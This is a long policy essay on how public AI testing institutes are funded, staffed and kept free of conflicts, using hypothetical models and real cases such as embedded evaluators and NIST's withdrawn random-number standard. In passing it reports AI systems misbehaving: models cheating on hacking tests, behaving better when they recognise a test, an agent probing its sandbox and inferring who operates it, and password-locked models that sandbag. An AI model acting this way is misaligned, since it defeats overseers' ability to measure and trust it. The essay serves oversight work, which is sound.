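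Stein and colleagues recommend paying for AI institutes and outside auditors with a mixture of public money and industry fees. The US Food and Drug Administration has worked this way since 1992, with pharmaceutical companies paying fees that fund its reviews of their clinical trials. Fees reduce the need for public money and let the budget grow with the number of products.

Charging companies for testing is dangerous if they can also choose who tests them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that whoever pays for a test should not control it. When Britain's financial regulator orders an outside review of a firm, the firm pays but the regulator can appoint the reviewer.

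Kalkar and colleagues would go further and pool the money. The law would require AI companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, choose a qualified verifier for each model, and pay the verifier as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. A company could object that a verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could block its use.

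Their model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must pay it a fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta cannot take that money back, but the Oversight Board will eventually need more.

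Kalkar and colleagues designed the pool for private verifiers, but a public institute could draw on a similar one. If the institute also built Rowan, Aldine would be paying a levy to a competitor. The administrator would have to make sure that none of the levy went towards training Rowan, and Rowan's builders should pay the same fee as everyone else. Otherwise Aldine could reasonably call the levy a subsidy for its rival.

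Gifts can also supplement a tight public budget. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a charitable foundation for NIST, similar to the one that has raised $2.2 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1995. The foundation could pay for fellowships that compete with AI companies' salaries, urgent evaluations of new models, and prizes for better tests.

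Donations to other foundations of this kind have caused disputes. Critics accused the National Football League of trying to influence which researchers would get its money for a government study of brain disease. There were also objections when Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet. The Federation of American Scientists would bar donors from decisions about projects, require them to disclose their interests and ban anonymous donations.

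These rules would make it hard for Aldine to buy a good result for Larch. They would do less to limit donors' influence over which subjects the institute tests, because donors can choose what to fund without speaking to a researcher. If many donors care about biological weapons and few care about fraud, the institute may have excellent biology tests and hardly any for fraud. Public money could fill the gap, but legislators might see the donations as a reason to provide less of it.

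Companies can also give computing or free use of their models. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The lab's announced job does not include judging their models, but it will have the expertise to tell whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. If the government asks it to assess an OpenAI or Anthropic model for that risk, the lab will be judging a company that supplies much of its resources.

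### Hiring people whom AI companies also want

FAS reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of most federal employees, and that senior researchers receive at least five times as much as that maximum. If the maximum is about $200,000, new PhDs often receive about $400,000 and senior researchers at least $1 million. The $300,000 in the earlier example is therefore a reasonable cost for a well-paid civil servant, including benefits, but too little for somebody paid at company rates.

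FAS points out that many leading researchers at companies have been looking for university jobs, despite far lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. A public institute can attract such people if it lets them choose interesting problems and publish what they find. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on particular models, so it has less to offer these researchers.

NIST has also caused some of its own difficulties. A 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which the Federation of American Scientists cites, attributed these to low pay and competition for talent, but also to a gender-imbalanced culture and a failure to pass on knowledge when people left. Higher salaries would not solve the last two problems.

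Governments can give an agency a special hiring authority, which typically lets it skip part of the usual recruitment procedure or pay above the usual scale. The House bill would let CAISSI hire a limited number of "critical technical experts". A tight limit could undo much of the benefit of a larger budget. If the limit were, say, 20, a budget of $20 million in the example would pay for 47 people, including 20 of these experts. Raising the budget to $100 million would pay for 233 people, but still only 20 experts.

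Moving the work outside government avoids the pay limits, which is one of FAS's main reasons for proposing a contractor-run laboratory. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that it may be wise to exempt the body that approves verifiers from government salary caps. Taxpayers would still have to fund the higher salaries, and the outside body's staff might earn several times as much as the officials who supervised it.

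Britain has created a team to recruit AI specialists into government and runs an Expert Exchange Programme to bring in people from outside. The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how companies train models and which questions a company would rather avoid, but they may also have friends at their old employers and sometimes own shares in them.

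A secondment, in which someone works for the institute temporarily before returning to their usual employer, is often the quickest way to borrow a skill. It is risky if the employer is an AI company. An engineer on loan from Aldine could not credibly test Larch, and could not test a rival's model without seeing secrets useful to Aldine. Universities and other public laboratories are safer sources, although an engineer from the laboratory that built Rowan could not credibly test Rowan.

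Fixed-term contracts bring in fresh knowledge, and some specialists will accept a low salary for two or three years but not for a whole career. However, towards the end of their contracts, staff will be looking for their next job, quite possibly at a company whose model they are testing. An institute can ask staff to report when they start talking to a possible employer, and then stop assigning them to test that company's models.

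Losing staff also does more harm to a small institute. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the secretary of commerce had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Three people would be about one in eight of the staff at an institute of 23.

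### Shareholdings and the ARIA dispute

AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, which FAS mentions as a complication for government employers. A tester who owns shares in Aldine could lose money by reporting that Larch is dangerous. Owning shares in a rival is also a problem, because the tester would gain from the same report.

The institute could require new staff to sell their shares, but people often cannot sell shares in a private company whenever they like. It could instead keep those staff away from Aldine's models (recusal). This works well in a large institute, but if a team has only three biology experts and two used to work for Aldine, the third will have to test Larch alone.

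In September 2026, Britain had a public argument about recusal involving Matt Clifford, who accepted a job at Anthropic while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Clifford had earlier advised the prime minister on AI. ARIA is a public body that funds ambitious research and has £1.2 billion for the same four years as AISI's settlement.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected two days after the announcement. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the job a "global lobbying role" and said the conflict of interest was clear, since much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to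 solve.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted Onwurah as saying that "questions remain".

The government published its account on 18 September in a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald. According to McDonald (2026), officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed them under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that he could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and if ARIA's information was protected. Stan (2026) says in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards lasted five days, but by McDonald's account officials had agreed them before the public knew about the job.

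McDonald let Clifford remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, under stricter conditions:

- Clifford would stay out of any decision about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during that time.
- ARIA would report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

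Nothing in the letters suggests that Clifford misused his position, and officials examined the conflict before the announcement. Their mistake was probably to treat it as a list of decisions he could avoid. The chair of a research agency also influences its priorities and hears about ideas long before any formal decision. The public learned of the job 33 days after officials did, so outsiders had no chance to object while the government was deciding whether he could stay.

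The same arrangement would work much less well at AISI. ARIA could avoid dealing with Anthropic for two months, but AISI has to test Anthropic's models, and a director who avoided every decision that might help or harm the company would have little left to do. Even a finding about an OpenAI model could benefit Anthropic. The head of a testing institute who accepts a job at an AI company should therefore leave the institute at once.

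Junior testers need a milder rule, such as six months of paid leave before they join a company whose models they have tested. By then, much of what they know about unreleased models will be out of date. If five of CAISSI's 23 people in the example left for such companies each year, their leave would cost $750,000, more than a tenth of its staff budget. AISI would pay about the same share if its staff left at the same rate, but it would have far more people to continue the tests.

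## Working with companies on standards and access to models

A testing institute depends on AI companies even if none of its staff own shares in them. The companies' engineers know how the newest models work, so a committee that excludes them may write a standard that is soon out of date. The institute also cannot test an unreleased model until its developer provides access. Aldine may therefore help write a test, supply Larch for it and then argue about the result.

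### How a committee makes a standard

Suppose two laboratories measure how much Larch helps beginners with a dangerous biological procedure. One gives its recruits two days and the other gives them eight weeks, and the results differ widely. Somebody proposes a common protocol. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, the proposal would go through roughly these stages:

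1. **Need.** A member proposes the standard. The countries active in the relevant committee vote on whether to start, and several must offer experts to do the work.
2. **Draft.** A working group of those experts writes the text. ISO does not pay them, so most are there because an employer does.
3. **Comment.** National bodies collect objections at home and send them in, and the committee has to answer each one.
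4. **Vote.** The national bodies vote on the draft, and a draft that fails goes back to the committee.
5. **Revision.** Within five years of publication, members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

The committee works by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

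Suppose 24 active countries vote on the uplift protocol, 17 for and 7 against. The draft has enough support at 71%, but it fails because 29% against is too many. If six countries from outside the committee vote in favour, the 7 objections are only 23% of 30 votes, and the draft passes.

Companies have most of their influence on a standard before anybody votes. An engineer from Aldine can sincerely argue in the working group that an eight-week test is too expensive. If the group settles on two days, Larch will probably look safer, and few of the national bodies that vote on the finished draft will know why the group chose two days.

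The whole process often takes about three years, and Larch may be obsolete by then. Standards committees therefore do better with methods that will outlast a model, such as how to choose a comparison group, than with a list of scores that count as dangerous.

### How NIST contributes without being in charge

In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and federal law favours this arrangement. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies wherever that is lawful and practical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the White House budget office. The act also requires agencies to take part in these bodies' work when this serves the public interest, and makes NIST the coordinator.

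The US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out how federal agencies should work with the private bodies that write voluntary standards. A consensus body should be open to anyone with an interest, balance those interests, follow fair procedures and hear appeals. Officials may join its committees and vote on the same terms as other members. Their agency should send no more people than it needs and avoid dominating the group. An official's vote for a standard does not commit the government to using it.

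The American vote at ISO belongs to the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation, rather than to NIST. NIST influences standards mainly by providing good measurements and a usable text. In 2025 it began a pilot project of "zero drafts" for AI, in which its staff gather ideas from the public, write a starting text and give it to a private standards body, whose committee can then change anything in it.

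This arrangement works partly because NIST has no AI product to sell. If NIST had trained Rowan, its staff could still join the committees under the circular, but the other members would have good reason to read a NIST draft as warily as one from Aldine.

NIST has more control in computer security, because federal law makes it responsible for the standards that protect most civilian government systems. Companies around the world also adopt many of these standards, so a bad one, described below, did a lot of damage.

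### How Europe turns the AI Act into standards

The European Union gives voluntary standards more legal weight. The AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and achieve suitable accuracy. It does not explain how in technical detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply that detail, and they gave the work to their joint committee, JTC 21.

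When the committee finishes a standard, national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks whether it covers what the law requires. If the Commission then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the law. A company may use another method but must then prove that the method is good enough.

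The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC set up small groups to finish the slowest drafts, and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if it had already passed the public enquiry. They aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. Meanwhile EU legislators agreed to postpone the obligations themselves, which had been due in August 2026:

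| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If the standards do arrive by the end of December, developers of recruitment software will have less than a year to adapt. Skipping the final vote saves some months but removes national bodies' last chance to stop a bad text.

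The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. These company members and consultants may well know the most about the subject, but their employers will have to follow the standards, and a loose standard costs them less. Few charities or small firms can afford to send somebody to meetings for three years.

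These standards cover high-risk systems built with Larch, but not Larch itself. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies for now on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies and others.

### Consortia, test sites and shared data

Besides its standards work, NIST does laboratory work with companies, usually under a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract Congress authorised in 1986. The company and the federal laboratory may both contribute staff and equipment. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. They can agree to keep some results confidential for up to five years.

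An institute should exclude safety findings from any clause that keeps results secret for five years. Such a clause might be reasonable if NIST and Aldine were inventing a better sensor, but it would be unacceptable if it covered a finding that Larch helps people make toxins.

NIST used these agreements to build its AI consortium, which it launched in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. More than 200 organisations joined, including the main AI companies, universities and civil society groups. They worked on guidance on how to test models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses and label AI-generated content. NIST still decided what to publish under its own name.

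No single company can easily steer a consortium with so many members, although a large company, unlike a small charity, can send someone to every working group. A consortium also avoids some of the difficulties NIST has in dealing with companies one at a time. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2005 inspector general's report that found NIST's purchasing procedures could obstruct innovation.

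NIST also supplies reference data, which let different laboratories test against the same material. The best-known example in AI is MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits that researchers adapted from NIST's collections. For years, almost everyone who studied machine learning tried a program on it. Public data stop being a good test once developers have trained on them, so for face recognition, developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers have never seen.

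A test site of this kind is harder to arrange for a large language model. Aldine may refuse to let Larch's weights leave its computers. The institute then has to send its questions to Aldine's servers, where Aldine could record them and train the next model on the answers. The institute can ask Aldine to promise not to keep the questions, but it will struggle to check whether Aldine has kept that promise.

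Staff exchanges spread knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer from Aldine might spend a year at NIST learning how to estimate measurement error, and a NIST scientist might learn at Aldine how training runs fail. The exchange is safest when both work on methods and neither works on a current test of Larch or competing models.

Britain's AI Standards Hub, by contrast, is a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, which does AI research, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), with government support. It keeps a searchable database of standards, trains people to take part in standards committees, holds events and researches which standards are missing, but does not write standards itself. It also tries to bring in small firms and civil society groups, which could make committees like JTC 21 less lopsided.

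The British Standards Institution represents Britain at ISO. Scientists at the National Physical Laboratory are used to asking whether two laboratories would get the same result and how large the error might be. For the uplift protocol, they might test how much the result changes with different recruits before anyone argues about what result is acceptable. A separate organisation, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, accredits testing laboratories, which means checking that they are competent.

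Under this division, NPL could help design a test that Rowan had to pass, but NPL would not have built Rowan, chaired the committee or approved the laboratory that ran the test.

### Lending a model to a public institute

Governments have usually gained access to unreleased models by asking companies for it. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither the institute nor the companies published the full agreements, so outsiders must infer the terms largely from how the agreements worked in practice.

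At a minimum, a company can let testers send questions to the finished model. Testers learn more if they can also read the model's step-by-step reasoning or use a version with its safeguards turned down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company gives outside evaluators models with reduced safeguards for hacking tests, because the normal safeguards block the behaviour they want to measure. Such a model is also more dangerous to lend. Anthropic notes that these tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles and that evaluators run them many thousands of times, and it requires evaluators to follow extra security practices.

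**When the institute gets access.** Testers have often received the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model might cause harm while employees are using it inside the company, long before release. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which testers cannot learn by questioning the finished one. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo, a private evaluation group, was preparing to work inside AI companies when it published this argument, so it had something to gain from it. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its point about timing, because the attack came from OpenAI models that were still in development.

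The developer normally sees test findings first, which makes sense for security flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found flaws that could let an attacker take over computers ChatGPT Agent was using, and that the company fixed them within one business day. If the centre had published first, attackers could have used the flaws before OpenAI fixed them.

In 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on a Claude model and on OpenAI's o1. But in May that year the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had published results for models identified only by colours. Readers learned what the technology could do in general, but could not tell which company should have done better. The institute tells job applicants that it has "priority access to top models", and it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. An institute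 that values this access may well prefer not to name the models it tests.

For Larch, a good access agreement would set in advance how long Aldine has to repair a flaw, say 60 days. After that, the institute could publish its findings whether or not Aldine had repaired the flaw. Aldine could correct errors in the findings and remove trade secrets, but the institute could report that Aldine had removed something.

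### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered outsiders much deeper access to the company. The offer followed the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a team of "embedded" evaluators with lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

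Comparing Anthropic's outside evaluators to bank supervisors is generous, because a supervisor works for the government and the bank cannot choose another, whereas Anthropic would pick its own evaluators. But according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish without its editorial control.

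OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on contracts. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

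Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies disputed parts of this picture. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. However, Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. This is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control, because new firms are the least able to resist pressure.

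Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion that rested on private evidence, so readers could see where they had to trust METR because they could not check the evidence themselves.

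Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying for the work but says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has a large business partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, so it could lose more than its fee if it writes a harsh report.

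More than 100 researchers and others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, a condition Accenture would find hard to meet. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the non-profit evaluator Transluce, also signed. Two months after the letter, Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI and published the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

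| Subject | What the letter's signatories wanted | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees doing similar work | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Staff | Evaluators free of ties to the company | OpenAI approves each person, checking security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
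| Money | No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| Editing | Full editorial control for the evaluator | Editorial control for Transluce, but OpenAI sees the report first |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets | OpenAI may request removal of trade secrets and other non-public information |
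| Unreleased models | Public release of findings and evidence | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| The board | Prompt, unfiltered contact | The full report goes to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most damaging term. Embedding evaluators was supposed to catch dangers that arise before release, but if Transluce finds one in an internal model, the public will not hear about it from Transluce. The board committee will hear about it, which is useful if its members act. Transluce can also report which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

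OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named three other assessors: Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against unverified claims, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

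Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She said colleagues "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

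Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

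Kalkar and colleagues worry that everyone will get used to evaluations on the companies' terms, and that these will be designed around developers' questions rather than those of the hospitals and employers that use the models. The pilots are still better than having no access. They were voluntary and quick to arrange, and legislators can use the published terms as a list of clauses to improve.

A public institute could send its own staff into companies and would not need OpenAI to pay for its computing. But if the institute also built Rowan, it would itself be an AI developer, and a rule against working at two AI developers at once would bar its staff from Aldine entirely.

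### The random number standard that NIST withdrew

Government agencies, like companies, can distort a public standard when they help write it. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways for computers to generate random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also breaks into foreign ones. The NSA therefore had a conflict of interest, because a weak standard would make foreign communications easier to break into but American ones harder to protect.

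Computers use random numbers to make the keys that encrypt messages, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG keeps a secret number, called its state. It combines the state with a public constant, Q, to produce an output, and with another, P, to produce its next state. The constants are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure that makes this combining easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. But whoever chose the constants might know a hidden relation between them.

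Ordinary arithmetic can show why that is dangerous. In this example, Q is 5, P is 10, the secret state is 7, and we keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. The output, which outsiders can see, is the remainder of 5⁷, or 17. The next state, which they can't see, is the remainder of 10⁷, or 14.

The designer, however, chose 10 because 5³ leaves a remainder of 10. Cubing the output therefore gives the next state. Here, 17³ is 4,913, which leaves 14. The designer can then predict every later output, starting with 5¹⁴, which leaves 13.

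With numbers this small, anyone could find the hidden 3 by trial and error. The smallest curve in the real standard has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, so only the person who chose the constants could know the relation. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possible values.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possible back door in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of using it. NIST kept the generator in the standard, which also described how users could produce their own constants. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed for its adoption, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator, and formally removed it from the standard in 2015. The journalist Joseph Menn reported that the NSA had paid the security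 company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency kept the hidden relation. But NIST had accepted constants whose origin it could not explain, and it could not reassure anyone. Others could exploit the design too. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed that intruders had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the constant Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG with their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

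In 2014 NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review what had gone wrong. Several of them concluded that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's expertise. The committee wanted NIST to keep consulting the NSA, as federal law required, but to hire more cryptographers of its own so that it could judge the agency's advice and reject it if necessary. It also recommended fuller public records of how NIST reached its decisions, more outside review and more use of open competitions.

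NIST had already run successful competitions, and in 2016 it opened another for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers from many countries submitted designs and then tried to break each other's. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. The first standards from the competition, which NIST published in 2024, did not include SIKE.

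Similar remedies would suit a measurement institute that takes advice from Rowan's builders, who may well know best how to test a large model. The institute could use their proposals as long as it published who had proposed what, invited outsiders to look for flaws in the test, and employed people who understood the test well enough to reject a proposal.

### The unexplained curve seeds

The NSA also supplied the elliptic curves in a digital signature standard that NIST adopted in 2000, and people suspected these curves for years. A public formula generated each curve from a long number called a seed, so nobody could simply write down a curve with a weakness they knew about. But the NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

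A dishonest designer could have chosen the seed by trial and error. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried about a million seeds and published one that produced a weak curve. Anyone who ran the formula on that seed would still have got the published curve, and the seed would have looked as random as any other.

Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal Claude models had taken under half an hour to trace the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee remembered one. Filippo Valsorda (October 2026), a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he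 had reproduced the result.

An ordinary origin for the seeds makes a back door in the curves much less likely, though in principle somebody could have restarted the program many times and kept a seed they liked. It does not remove the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG, because the suspicious constant there, Q, is a separate number. The NSA could have avoided most of the suspicion about the curves by publishing a short note in 2000 on how it made the seeds.

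## How much model work a testing institute needs

An institute can reject a bad test proposed by Rowan's builders only if its staff know how tests go wrong. They learn this mostly by running models, so even an institute that never intends to build one has to do some model work.

### Why a tester has to run models

Suppose Larch, Aldine's model, completes a hacking exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. Language models respond partly at random, so another ten attempts might easily give 4 successes or 8. A result of 6 in 10 shows only that the true rate probably lies between 31% and 83%. With 60 in 100, the range narrows to 50–69%. The institute needs computers to run all these attempts. It also needs a fixed copy of Larch, because Aldine may change the public version from week to week. AISI has published a free tool that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise enough.

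The result also depends on how many attempts and how much computing the institute allows. If Larch breaks into a simulated network in 2% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed both the abilities it measured and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

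Testers need practice in elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do), or a model's scores will be too low. Scores can also be too high if the model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so testers have to read the records of what a model did as well as count its successes. AISI has written software for this work, including Inspect, a testing framework it made public in 2024.

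Finally, the computers have to be secure. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into an isolated part of its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Models with known faults

A laboratory can check a thermometer in melting ice because it already knows that melting ice is at 0°C. Nobody knows exactly which faults Larch has, so to check a test, researchers sometimes train models with faults they have chosen and see whether the test finds them.

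In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI did this for "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models for another team to judge. It trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the question included a password. To confirm that the ability was still there, the researchers required each of these two models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models hid nothing, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

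The testers, a team of three or four people, did not know how their colleagues had trained the models. After 160 hours of combined work, they had judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

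Training a model on a single correct answer from a test always restored the ability it had been hiding. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

If the testers had been judging commercial models, they would have had no way to discover the four mistakes they made in the first round. The study doesn't give an error rate for AISI's real tests, however, because it involved one team of testers and ten models, including five from an easier practice round. The researchers also trained the fault in directly, as a dishonest developer might, and a model that sandbags for another reason could be easier or harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues published the flawed models, so other laboratories can try their own methods on them.

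### What each level of model work adds

| Model work | What it adds to testing | Conflict it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Running other people's models | Repeated measurements, and practice in drawing out abilities | Dependence on developers for access, and responsibility for what the agents do |
| Fine-tuning small models | Checks on the tests themselves, and on whether safeguards survive further training | Researchers may defend a method because they invented it |
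| Hosting a model for government | Records of how people use the model and where it fails | A bad finding interrupts a colleague's service |
| Training a national model | Experience of how faults arise in a large training run | Self-review, and competition with the companies it tests |

A serious tester almost has to run and fine-tune models. In October 2026, AISI reported on a safeguard for protein models that removes dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard worked, but it would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which testers could not have learned just by asking the finished models questions. This level of model work creates only a mild conflict of interest, and Taylor and colleagues were willing to publish results that made their own methods look poor.

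The institute can more easily do without hosting. Records of real use are valuable because officials ask questions that no tester would think of. But a ministry that hosts Larch could remove personal details from those records and share them with the institute. The institute would then get most of the benefit without receiving complaints when the service stops.

The experience of training a large model is the hardest to replace. Someone who has only fine-tuned models has never seen a fault develop during months of training. But researchers can learn some of this without building a national model. AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study whether attackers could corrupt a model by planting material in its training data, and found that this may be easier than people had believed. The researchers trained models from scratch just for these experiments, so they didn't have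 to provide a model for others to use or justify one to a minister.

Some faults may appear only in the largest models. A public tester would have to rely on companies' accounts of those faults or place its own staff inside the companies. That is a disadvantage, but it seems too small to justify training Rowan just to make the testers better, so a government that wants Rowan should have another reason for building it.

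### Reference tools and competing products

Testing institutes also write software, some of which resembles the products they test. NIST's work on biometrics (recognising people by their faces or fingerprints) shows when this is a problem.

NIST ranks face recognition algorithms that developers submit. It has also written fingerprint software, including programs that find the points where ridges end or split, compare two prints, and grade a print's quality. An agency can use the grade to decide whether to take a print again. NIST published its first quality program, NFIQ, in 2004. It later developed a successor with German government agencies and others. That program became the reference implementation of an international standard, which is a working example that developers can check their own software against.

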